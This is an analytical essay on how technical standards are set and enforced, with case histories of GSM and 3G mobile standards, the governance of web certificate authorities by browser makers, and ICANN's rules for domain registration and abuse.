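In mobile telephony, a detailed standard designed by committee succeeded. In the 1980s most European countries had an analogue mobile network that did not work with its neighbours', while the United States had a single analogue standard, approved by its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The two sides swapped approaches for the second generation, which was digital. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) traces how Europe's postal and telephone administrations set up a working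 group in 1982 to design one system for the continent, which became GSM, the Global System for Mobile Communications. In 1987 operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to deploy it by the start of 1991, and a European directive reserved radio spectrum for it.

GSM was much more detailed than IP. An earlier draft of the same article, *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (2001), lists some of what GSM fixed: separate bands for signals to and from the phone, channels 200 kHz wide, the modulation method, and how callers share a channel. The American regulator let operators choose among four incompatible systems, including GSM and its main rival, CDMA, a design backed by the US company Qualcomm.

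Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, but the FCC did not finish its first auction of spectrum for the new digital services until March 1995. By then every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator.

GSM took about a decade from the first working group to the first service, which is not obviously faster than OSI. But it had advantages that OSI's purchasing rules did not provide. No digital rival had an installed base in Europe, and the states that endorsed the standard also controlled the spectrum, so operators could not simply use something else. The operators had also promised to build the network by a set date.

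American callers lost less from incompatibility than computer users would have because, as Gandal and colleagues point out, the networks were interconnected and a customer on one could call a customer on any other. The networks shared a minimal standard for passing calls between them, while operators competed over the radio design. Customers could not take a handset from one network to another, but this mattered mainly where coverage was patchy.

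### What the diffusion studies found

Two groups of economists tested whether a single standard led more people to buy mobile phones. They took their subscriber and price data from the same commercial database and reached opposite conclusions.

The 2001 draft by Gandal and colleagues uses 146 observations from 25 developed countries between 1994 and 1999 to relate the number of subscribers to price, population, income, the year and whether a country had several digital standards. Other factors being equal, countries with several standards had about 27 percent more subscribers (a coefficient of 0.24, with a t-statistic of 1.62), although they should have had fewer if incompatibility had held back adoption. The difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data would fit anything from about 5 percent fewer subscribers to 70 percent more. Gandal and colleagues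 concluded that Europe's early lead probably came from launching earlier.

This evidence is weak. Only about 15 percent of the observations had several standards. The subscriber totals include analogue customers, which makes a country like the United States, which already had a large analogue network, look better. The study treats price as given, although demand affects price. The draft was labelled preliminary and incomplete, and the article its writers published in 2003 has no regression and leaves the question to future research.

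*Entry, Standards and Competition* (Koski and Kretschmer, 2005) used data from 1991 to 2000, also for 25 countries in its main estimates. It examined separately when digital service began, what it cost, and how fast it spread. Countries with a single standard tended to launch earlier. In the preferred model, a country that had not yet launched did so at about twelve times the rate if it had one standard, though estimates from the other versions ranged from four to twenty-seven times. Opening the fixed-line telephone market to competition had an effect of similar size.

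They had to correct for selection when estimating the speed of adoption. Nobody can measure how fast phones spread in a country before it has a network, and countries that launch early are probably the more promising markets, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of the standard with the effect of being a good market. They estimated each country's likelihood of having launched and used it to correct the adoption estimates. The correction raised the coefficient on a single standard from 0.4, which was not statistically significant, to 11.8, which is just significant with a standard error of 5.1.

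Prices were higher under a single standard. Koski and Kretschmer's explanation is that operators with incompatible systems compete hard for early customers, who will find it costly to switch later. Higher prices slow adoption, and in their corrected estimates this effect cancels about 10.6 of the 11.8, leaving a small and very uncertain net gain from standardisation.

These coefficients are so large that they should be read with caution. Taken literally, the price estimate means that a single standard multiplied prices by more than 250,000. The likely cause is that the model also has a separate term for each country, and a country's choice of standard hardly changed over the period, so the method cannot cleanly separate the effect of the standard from other differences between countries. The signs of the coefficients may still be informative. Koski and Kretschmer also say they did not adjust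 their standard errors for the two-step method, so the significance of the adoption result may be overstated. Nokia, which favoured GSM, paid for part of the research.

Neither study separates the effect of the standard from other differences between the continents. In the United States and Canada, and in Mexico until 1999, mobile users paid to receive calls as well as to make them. Koski and Kretschmer found that this slowed adoption, but their data could not separate the rule from other features of the three countries. Europe also released spectrum early as part of the GSM agreement, so part of the benefit they credit to one standard may have come from the spectrum. Together, the studies support the claim that agreeing on GSM helped Europe start sooner, but they provide much weaker evidence on whether it helped phones spread faster after that.

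### The third generation

The next change of technology was a harder test of the method, which Europe tried to repeat. European and Japanese companies expected a single design on one worldwide band, with upgrades at a predictable pace, and according to *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) the plan's failure shocked the market leaders. Europe's standards institute approved the WCDMA design before any working technology existed, by a weighted vote that needed 71 percent. The weights were based on European turnover, which favoured European manufacturers. The European Community set a deadline of the end of 2002 for service, and no operator in a member state met it with WCDMA.

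The rival, CDMA2000, was an upgrade to the CDMA networks that American and some Asian operators already ran. By the end of January 2003 it had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, compared with 160,000 for WCDMA, according to Gandal and colleagues. In Japan the two competed directly. KDDI, which sold CDMA2000, had more than 5.3 million customers, while NTT DOCOMO expected to miss its target of 320,000 WCDMA customers.

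Those figures are early, and WCDMA later became the more widely used of the two. But GSM operators had to build a largely new network, because WCDMA was essentially incompatible with GSM. GSM's detailed specification had helped Europe start quickly but gave its operators no easy route to the next generation. WCDMA's core coding technique came from second-generation CDMA, which operators had been able to try on a large scale only in countries that had not required everyone to use GSM.

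## Case history: certificate authorities and the browsers that oversee them

The essentials of X.509, the certificate format that survived from OSI, have hardly changed since 1988. The rules for the companies that issue certificates have grown from almost nothing into a long rulebook, which browser makers enforce by rejecting certificates from companies that break it. The web is therefore a good case for studying what a conduct standard can achieve when a gatekeeper enforces it.

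### How an authority vouches for a site

When a browser opens a bank's website, it must verify that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The site signs data with a secret number, its private key, and anyone can check the signature with a linked number, the public key. A certificate binds the public key to a domain name. A certificate authority, a company or public body that browsers trust for this purpose, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

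Each browser relies on a root store, the list of authorities it accepts. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a site whose certificate comes from an unrecognised authority can trigger a warning or an error page. Authorities normally sign with intermediate certificates and keep the root key locked away, so the browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate to a root on its list.

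In ordinary use, any authority on the list can vouch for any site. Suppose a browser trusts 100 independent authorities and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. The bank bears that risk even if it buys its certificate from the most careful authority, because an attacker can exploit a failure at any of the others.

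X.509 did little about this. The standard, written by the CCITT, the telephone standards committee, specified the fields of a certificate: the issuer, the holder, the dates of validity, the key and the signature. It required issuers to satisfy themselves of the holder's identity, but little else. Each authority set its own policy on how to check identity, how long a certificate should last, how to guard the signing key and whom to tell after a break-in. That was enough for certificates to work in every browser, and commercial authorities were selling them to websites by the mid-1990s.

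### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs its downfall. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed on 19 July, after they repaired a broken automated test. They revoked the rogue certificates they knew of and believed they had contained the problem.

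They had missed at least one rogue certificate. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome was blocking Google's site. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, and it had caught a DigiNotar certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Somebody had been using the certificate to intercept traffic for weeks. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered it, 95 percent of them in Iran, though they call this a very rough guide to the number of people. They identified 531 rogue certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder had controlled and altered.

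Browser makers acted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar from Firefox: the company had kept the breach quiet for six weeks, nobody knew its extent, and attackers were using the fraudulent certificates. Mozilla first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state, because the government's own computer emergency team had judged them safe. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assessment, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

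The forged certificate was detected by luck, when the user complained 49 days after it was issued. The browsers then took less than a week to punish the certificate authority.

### Common rules and public logs

Certificate authorities and browser makers were already drafting common rules through a joint body, the CA/Browser Forum, before the DigiNotar breach. The forum adopted the Baseline Requirements in late 2011, to take effect in July 2012. These cover how an authority must verify control of a domain, how it must protect its keys, how long certificates may last and when it must revoke them. The forum is voluntary and cannot punish anyone. The rules are binding because the companies that run root stores (chiefly Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google) require authorities to comply and undergo regular audits to stay on the list.

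Audits would not have told Google about a forged certificate for google.com. Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed and the IETF published in 2013, addresses that problem in a few steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several public logs, which anybody can read.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually a day.
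3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects a certificate without enough timestamps from logs it recognises.
4. Monitors, which may be run by companies, researchers or the site's owner, read every new entry and raise the alarm when a certificate appears that the owner never requested.

An operator could still cheat by promising to add an entry and then leaving it out, or by removing one later. The logs guard against this with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change completely if the data changes at all. The log hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one remains. The operator signs and publishes this top hash.

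To prove that certificate 3 is in a log of eight, the operator supplies the hash of certificate 4, the combined hash of certificates 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. The checker hashes certificate 3, hashes the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the published top hash. The proof takes three hashes because each one doubles the number of certificates covered, and 2³ = 8. A billion certificates require 30 hashes, since 2²⁹ is about 537 million and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, while a list of all the certificates' hashes would take up 32 gigabytes.

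A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. When they connect to a site, browsers mostly rely on the timestamps and leave these proofs to auditors.

The log specification is a thin standard. It fixes a format and a few procedures, but it does not try to define a careful issuer or stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. However, a forger who wants to deceive an enforcing browser has to submit the forged certificate to a log, where the victim can see it. Chrome did not require log timestamps on all newly issued certificates until April 2018, nearly five years after the specification was published, and Firefox did not follow until 2025.

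### Symantec, 2017–18

The logs soon helped uncover problems at Symantec, an authority far larger than DigiNotar whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. On 19 January 2017 a researcher searching the logs posted a list of questionable Symantec certificates. Google investigated, and its Chrome team reported in March that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without adequate supervision. It objected that only the 127 were wrongly issued and that no consumers had been harmed. The 30,000 are better understood as certificates whose checks nobody could vouch for.

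Symantec had issued too many certificates for browsers to stop trusting them all at once. They made up more than 30 percent of valid certificates in January 2015, and they accounted for 42 percent of the certificate checks that Firefox measured. The Chrome team feared that a sudden cut-off would show people so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them, so it proposed shortening the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates release by release. Site owners complained that they could not tell from the schedule when their own sites would break, and one asked why 30,000 bystanders should suffer for Symantec's mistakes.

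Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a simpler final plan. In April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject all others from Symantec's old systems. Google had conceded in the July version of the plan that this was significantly later than its first proposed date, August 2017. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, a competitor, rather than rebuild it.

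Browsers fully removed Symantec 21 months after the public posting, whereas DigiNotar's removal took a few days. Part of the difference is justified, because DigiNotar's forged certificates were used against real people and nobody showed the same for Symantec's misissued ones. But Symantec's size also gave it more time, because a gatekeeper's threat of removal is weakest against an issuer that much of the web depends on. The threat was still strong enough to end Symantec's certificate business.

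### Entrust, 2024

The Entrust case began with a much smaller fault. On 4 March 2024 a member of Chrome's team, writing in a personal capacity, told Entrust that some of its extended-validation certificates lacked a link to its statement of practices. For this type of certificate, the authority also checks the organisation's legal identity. Every one that Entrust had issued since a recent rule change had the same defect, and Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the number at about 26,668.

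The cause was a mismatch between two of the forum's documents. A revision of the Baseline Requirements had changed this type of field from optional to "not recommended", while the separate guidelines for extended validation still required the link. Entrust followed the revision without checking the guidelines. The company's representative admitted the error but at first refused to stop issuing the certificates or to revoke them (van Brouwershaven, 2024, in *Entrust*). He argued that the missing link harmed nobody, that many thousands of customers (including banks and governments) would have to replace certificates by hand, and that the forum should amend the rule. Entrust drafted a ballot to do so.

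The replies on Mozilla's public tracker were hostile. One contributor pointed out that Entrust could comply at once by putting the link back, and asked why 24,000 certificates were too many to revoke when others had revoked 2.7 million in five days. Another noted that van Brouwershaven was vice-chair of the forum whose rules he was excusing his company from following. Entrust gave way, but the rules allowed only five days for revocation, and by 1 May it had revoked just 55 percent of the affected certificates.

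On 27 June Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. The cut-off came on 12 November, just over eight months after the first report. According to the rival authority DigiCert, Apple and Mozilla set their own dates within three weeks of Chrome's. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo, early in 2025.

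The missing link alone did not deserve this. In *Entrust in Trouble*, Ristić (2024) defends the severity on the grounds that technical mistakes matter little when an authority handles them well, but Entrust had repeatedly broken its promises. Browser makers cannot observe an authority's internal workings, so they use its response to a trivial fault to judge how it would respond to a serious one. The weakness of this reasoning is that any clause in a long rulebook can become a test of an authority's character, even if it contradicts another clause.

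The logs let Chrome disrupt Entrust's customers less than it had Symantec's. Chrome rejected only certificates whose log timestamps fell after the cut-off, so existing ones kept working until they expired. An issuer can backdate the issue date in its own certificate, but it cannot backdate a timestamp signed by someone else's log. Mozilla's engineers had worried about this kind of backdating in 2011. The minimal logging standard made the more comprehensive rules on issuers' conduct easier to enforce.

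### From 398 days to 47

The Baseline Requirements began as a document of a few dozen pages, and recent versions run to well over a hundred. Separate rulebooks cover extended validation, signed software, email and network security. The forum's ballots on web certificates went from number 22 in September 2019 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC22*, 2019) to number 102 by July 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), or roughly one proposal a month, though some failed.

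Certificate lifetimes show how the rules change. The first Baseline Requirements allowed 60 months and scheduled a cut to 39. In 2017 a proposal for 398 days failed, and the members settled on 825. A 2019 ballot proposed 398 days again, and every browser maker that voted supported it, but too few authorities did. In early 2020 Apple announced that its devices would reject any certificate issued from September of that year with a lifetime longer than 398 days. The other browser makers followed, and the forum then changed its rules to match.

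No authority opposed the next reduction when it came to a vote. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted yes and five abstained, and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. Adoption needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Discussion opened on 28 January 2025 and voting ended on 11 April. After a 30-day period for members to declare patents, the change took effect on 16 May, 108 days after it was formally proposed (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*).

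*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the schedule:

| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By the last of these dates, an authority may also rely on an earlier check of domain control for only 10 days, down from 398. Apple proposed the ballot and gave several reasons in its supporting text. A certificate is accurate on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as domains change hands and keys leak. Revocation, the official remedy, works badly because browsers cannot always reach the services that list revoked certificates. Shorter lifetimes also make it quicker to abandon a type of cryptography that turns out to be weak. Website operators must renew more often as a result. A site renewing at the limit needs a new certificate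 about once a year under the old rule and nearly eight times a year under the last step, which in practice means automating the task.

As of December 2026, the first cut has been in force for almost nine months. Certificates issued just before it can remain valid until mid-April 2027, so the 100-day limit will begin before the last 398-day certificates expire. The first cut also required a cleanup ballot in July 2026 to bring the extended-validation rules into line, a milder form of the mismatch that had caused problems for Entrust.

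Browsers also set rules of their own, without needing a vote by the certificate authorities. Mozilla stops trusting root keys for websites once they are more than 15 years old (Mozilla, *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*). DigiCert has told customers that from September 2027 Chrome will accept at most two active roots from each authority. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 4 December that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites that depend on certain authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type.

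### The failure that the rules missed

In October 2026 a researcher found that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated eight of its intermediate keys so badly that anybody could recover them. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered them and found that one private key was the number 4. None was larger than 237, so an attacker needed at most a few hundred guesses, while a proper key would have required more than anyone could make. The keys dated from April 2025, the month eMudhra voted for shorter certificates. The fault went undetected for eighteen months despite audits and the forum's detailed rules.

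The browsers again responded quickly. According to the incident page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the researcher told the root programmes on 17 October, and Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, followed by Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. The logs contained no entries for the eight intermediates from the period when they were vulnerable, which indicates that nobody could have used them against browsers that require log timestamps, as Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari do.

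Browsers' enforcement protects only their own users. Apps, programming tools and household devices use the same certificates, but often keep their own copy of the browsers' list of trusted roots and have no reliable way to learn that a certificate has been revoked. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an Apple notice warning that several command-line tools on Macs ignored the block. It also includes a forecast by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda that the clean-up would be bigger than the one for Heartbleed, a notorious flaw found in 2014.

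Earlier the same month, hijackers took over three country-code domains, the national endings of web addresses. This led to counterfeit certificates for major services, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*. The case shows another limit, since an authority that checks control of a domain exactly as the rules require can still be deceived by someone who controls the records above that domain.

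### Article 45 and the limits of browser power

European law has taken the opposite approach. A 2014 EU regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, created qualified website certificates, which contain the verified legal identity of a site's owner. A member state must approve and supervise the authorities that issue them. Browsers were free to ignore the scheme and largely did. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revised Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise these certificates and show the owner's identity to users.

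Supporters wanted people to be able to see which company was behind a website, which ordinary certificates do not show. They also objected that a handful of browser makers, nearly all American, could decide which European firms could sell certificates, and argued that public supervisors with legal duties were better suited to that role.

Mozilla and several hundred security researchers campaigned against the text in 2023. Their chief worry was that a government could appoint an authority that browsers could not remove, then use it to forge certificates and read people's traffic in any country. They were also concerned about a clause that barred mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. On a strict reading, it could have stopped browsers from requiring log timestamps or newer security rules.

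The regulation that entered into force in May 2024 kept the duty to recognise and display the certificates, with a partial exemption for small new browser makers. Negotiators added a statement that browsers remain free to secure connections with the technology they consider most appropriate. Browsers may also take precautionary measures when they have substantiated concerns about a breach affecting particular certificates. They must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the authority's status, it can ask the browser to reverse the measure.

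DigiNotar is the best available evidence on this dispute, and it mostly supports the critics. It was supervised and registered with a Dutch regulator, but the regulator did not end the registration until about two weeks after browsers began to act. The Dutch state at first wrongly judged its own certificates safe, and Mozilla relied on that judgement. However, the state corrected itself within days, and its public withdrawal of trust prompted browser makers that had not yet acted to do so. Under the new text, a browser could still have blocked DigiNotar immediately. Entrust would have been harder to remove, since a long record of poor compliance is not obviously a "breach of security" affecting an identified set of certificates.

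### How well the system kept pace

Common requirements for certificate issuers took effect only after websites had depended on commercial certificates for more than fifteen years, and the worst known breach happened before then. Since then the requirements have kept up reasonably well with changes in technology. The latest cut in certificate lifetimes took 108 days, but that figure makes the forum look faster than it has been, because proposals for a 398-day limit failed in both 2017 and 2019 before Apple imposed one outside the forum.

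New uses of certificates have needed little permission. Any new kind of website or app can use one, and the format did not change as free automated issuers such as Let's Encrypt spread encryption across the web. Certificates are also used for purposes other than websites, such as proving a client computer's identity to a server, but the rulebook has begun to restrict these uses. From June 2026, Chrome's policy bars the roots in its store from such purposes, according to Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, and operators who relied on those roots for this must find another source of certificates.

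People who use a major browser are much safer than in 2011, because a forged certificate now has to appear in public and browser makers can act on it within a day. Software outside the browsers has no comparable protection. The externality argument fits both results, because careful issuance spread where a party with no stake in selling certificates could refuse them and lagged where nobody could refuse them.

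The resulting system falls midway between minimal standards and comprehensive rulebooks. Websites face almost no rules beyond getting a valid certificate, while the few dozen companies that issue certificates face hundreds. Those companies apply the same rules millions of times, and the theory predicts that detailed rules are worthwhile in such cases.

A certificate authority that thinks a browser maker has wronged it has no appeal inside the system and can only sue or complain to competition regulators. When Firefox stopped trusting DigiNotar, a reader complained that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and that due process required an outside party. A Mozilla engineer answered that no authority has a right to a place in Firefox, and that users who disagree can choose another browser. That argument is weaker for Chrome, because most people use it and sites need to work in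 it. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors. Browser makers do publish their reasons, and Mozilla debates removals in public, which makes arbitrary decisions embarrassing.

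## Case history: domain name registration

A web certificate confirms who controls a domain name. For most names, companies under contract to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, decide who gets the name in the first place. ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California. Like the browser makers, it is a gatekeeper, because a company cannot sell names under .com or .org without its approval, but it has used that power much more slowly than the browser makers have.

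### One list, many sellers

When somebody types example.org into a browser, the computer finds the site's numerical address in four steps, unless it or its internet provider has kept the answer from an earlier visit:

1. It asks a root server. All root servers hold the same list of endings, such as .org, .com and .de, with the machines responsible for each.
2. The root server's reply points to the registry for .org, the one organisation that keeps the master list of names under that ending.
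3. The registry's reply points to the servers that the owner of example.org has chosen.
4. Those servers return the address.

People buy domain names from a registrar such as GoDaddy or Namecheap. The registrar asks the registry whether the name is free. If it is, the registry adds it to the list for that buyer, so the first person to ask for a name gets it.

Very little about domain name registration has to be uniform. There must be one root list, one registry for each ending and one holder for each name, and all computers must use the same message formats. Otherwise the same address could lead two people to different sites. These are connection standards, and they need little enforcement because a name is worth little if few computers can find it. Several groups ran rival root lists with their own endings in the 1990s, but few computers used them. Registrars decide most of the rest, including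 prices, payment methods, extras such as free web hosting and, within limits that ICANN has tightened, how carefully to check who is buying.

Until 1999 one company, Network Solutions, sold every name under .com, .net and .org on a US government contract. The government wanted competition and a private body to coordinate the system, and ICANN took on that role in late 1998. It separated registries, which keep the list of names, from registrars, which sell them, and it has a different kind of contract for each. These contracts cover generic endings such as .com and .top. Country endings such as .de follow local rules, and their operators have no agreement with ICANN on handling abuse (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, *INFERMAL*, 2025).

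The system has handled growth and new uses very well. It has grown from a few million names in 1998 to more than 350 million, and each name still has one holder. Online shops, social networks and phone apps all registered names without anyone having to rewrite the rules for them. Changing the lookup system itself has been harder. DNSSEC, an extension that lets a computer check that an answer is genuine, is still far from universal.

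### A dispute procedure, then longer contracts

Because domain names were registered first come, first served, people could profit by registering a company's name before the company did and offering to sell it back. In June 1998 the US government called for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, to study the problem. WIPO reported in April 1999, ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy that August, and a trademark owner filed the first case in December.

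Registrars must write the policy into their terms of sale. To win, a trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. One or three panellists decide the case on written arguments. They can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages. Either side can still go to court.

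WIPO, the largest of the five bodies that hear these cases, received 3,447 in 2018 (CircleID, *WIPO Reports Cybersquatting Cases Grew by 12% Reaching New Records in 2018*, 2019) and a record 6,282 in 2025 (Domain Name Wire, *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025*, 2026), only slightly more than the 6,192 of 2023. The other four bodies issue about 44 percent of decisions. The total across all five fell very slightly in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

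These numbers are a poor guide to how much cybersquatting there is. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consulting firm Interisle, puts the number of generic names registered in 2025 at nearly 85 million. Trademark owners contest only a few of them because they have to pay a fee of $1,500 or more. The procedure also offers nothing to people robbed through a fake bank site.

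ICANN has not changed the text of the policy since 1999. It has lasted because "bad faith" is an open-ended norm that panels interpret as new cases arrive. WIPO lists a 2025 dispute in which the holder argued that a cryptocurrency project entitled it to the name, and the panel rejected the claim under the existing policy. ICANN began reviewing its trademark protections in 2016 but left the dispute procedure for a second phase, which WIPO was still calling "long-anticipated" in January 2026.

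Meanwhile, the registrars' contract grew as ICANN replaced it in 2001, 2009 and 2013. The 2009 version followed the collapse of RegisterFly, a registrar whose customers lost control of their domain names, and it let ICANN penalize registrars without terminating their contracts. The 2013 version made registrars confirm a new owner's email address or phone number within 15 days. It also made them investigate reports of abuse, but did not specify what they had to do when they found it.

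### WHOIS meets the GDPR

From the start, ICANN also required registrars to publish each owner's name, postal address, email address and phone number in a public directory called WHOIS. The WHOIS protocol is minimal. A computer sends a domain name and gets the record back as plain text. The protocol can't identify who is asking, so police, journalists, spammers and stalkers all got the same record.

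European data-protection authorities raised concerns about WHOIS as early as 2003. In April 2016 the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and gave everyone two years to prepare. This comprehensive law requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. ICANN had no replacement ready. On 17 May 2018, eight days before the law began to apply, its board adopted a temporary specification under which registrars kept collecting registration data but could hide most of it from the public. Many hid it for customers worldwide, including companies, whose details the GDPR mostly does not cover, because sorting customers by type costs money and risks mistakes.

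On the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, ICANN sued EPAG, a German registrar that had decided to stop collecting separate administrative and technical contacts. Within a week, a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to collect them.

ICANN's rules limit a temporary specification to one year. A working group finished its recommendations for a permanent policy within that limit, in February 2019, but ICANN did not publish the policy until February 2024. Registrars did not have to comply fully until August 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply. An interim policy kept the 2018 arrangements in place in the meantime.

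That policy settled what data registrars collect and publish, but not who may see the unpublished data. In 2020 the working group proposed a central system for handling requests. ICANN's staff estimated that it might cost up to $107 million a year to run, and the board did not go ahead with it. In November 2023 ICANN opened a simpler service that passes requests to registrars, which can choose whether to take part.

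In 2015 the IETF published RDAP, a successor to WHOIS that can give different answers to different people. The connection standard for selective access therefore existed three years before it was needed. The delay came from ICANN's lack of a conduct rule on who should get which answer. Its members disagreed about that rule because protecting privacy, supporting policing and limiting registrars' costs called for different rules.

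Ordinary domain owners gained privacy, but investigators lost a quick way to connect crimes. An investigator who found one phishing site, a fake page that collects passwords, could look up its owner's email address in WHOIS and find other domains registered with the same address. Even false details helped, because criminals reused them.

ICANN's technical staff have since tested how many of those links public technical data can still reveal. They took new names that appeared on blocklists in September 2025 and looked for others with the same registrar, the same servers and nearly the same registration time. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* reports that 56.4 percent of the listed names had at least one such match. But the method found only 4.6 percent of the names before they appeared on blocklists, partly because many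 registries sent ICANN their data only once a week.

### Phishing and malware after 2024

Under contract amendments in force since 5 April 2024, a registrar that has actionable evidence of "DNS abuse" must promptly take appropriate action to stop or disrupt it. The term covers malware, phishing, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. In *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (CircleID, 2023), the chair of the registrars' group called this a baseline obligation. "Promptly" and "appropriate" are open-ended, so the 2024 text is closer to a principle than to a rulebook.

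ICANN's enforcement is small compared with the market. ICANN (2024) reported that its work led registrars to suspend 2,528 names in the first two months of enforcement. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, in which the registrar NiceNIC relays ICANN's figures, puts the two-year totals at nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 abusive names dealt with. Interisle found that 8.5 million of the generic names created in 2025 alone were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. The gap shows how little of the work can go through ICANN, though it does not measure what registrars miss, because they suspend many names without prompting.

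ICANN's dashboard shows that staff closed 14,018 abuse complaints from the public between July 2025 and June 2026 and marked 97 percent of them invalid (ICANN 2026). A surge of 6,000 invalid complaints in May raised that share, but it is still about 95 percent without May. ICANN checks only whether a complaint falls within its contracts and whether the registrar did its duty, so an invalid complaint may still concern a harmful site. The high share could mean that most people who complain misunderstand what the contracts cover, or that the contracts leave out most of the problems they report.

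Enforcement against abuse appears to have improved since the amendments, but malicious registrations have also increased. The Dutch registry SIDN, in *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rose from 84 to 94 percent by the end of 2024. Interisle's 2025 study, in a press release that RCN America (2025) reproduces, found that malicious registrations rose 149 percent in a year. If the two figures covered the same names, which is a rough assumption, 16 of every 100 malicious names would have stayed up before, compared with about 15 of every 249 afterwards. Registrars would be doing a much better job, but the public would be hardly any safer.

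Interisle also estimates that criminals bought about 20 percent of all new generic names in 2025, which the industry disputes. CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* explains the calculation. About 10 percent of the year's names were already on blocklists, and Interisle expected that share to reach 12 percent. It then applied an ICANN finding that for every three listed names there may be two linked ones not on any blocklist, which gives 12 × 5/3 = 20 percent. The last step is the weakest, because a single campaign that generated random six-character names accounted for much of what the ICANN study's method found, so the ratio can vary a lot between samples.

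Christian Dawson, who heads a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, also objects to the 10 percent. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse*, he notes that blocklists include scams and unwanted content that ICANN's definition of abuse leaves out. He argues, too, that a listing is weak grounds for suspension. A mail filter can quickly undo a mistaken block, but a registrar that suspends a name takes down every website and mailbox attached to it. Karen Rose and Greg Aaron of Interisle answer in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that security professionals build these lists from observed abuse, and that the lists tend to understate the problem. Dawson's point about suspension is good, but it does not make the names harmless. Even if half the listed names fell outside ICANN's definition, criminals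 and spammers would still be among the industry's larger customers.

### What attracts criminals

The best evidence on why abuse concentrates at some registrars and domain endings comes from a study by Nosyk and colleagues, commissioned by ICANN. They compared 1,066 pairs of registrar and domain ending, counting only names registered for phishing and excluding hacked sites. Each extra dollar of discount was associated with 49 percent more malicious names. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register names automatically through a programming interface had about five times as many. Restrictions on who may register were associated with 63 percent fewer, and checking the buyer's email or phone before the sale with 70 percent fewer.

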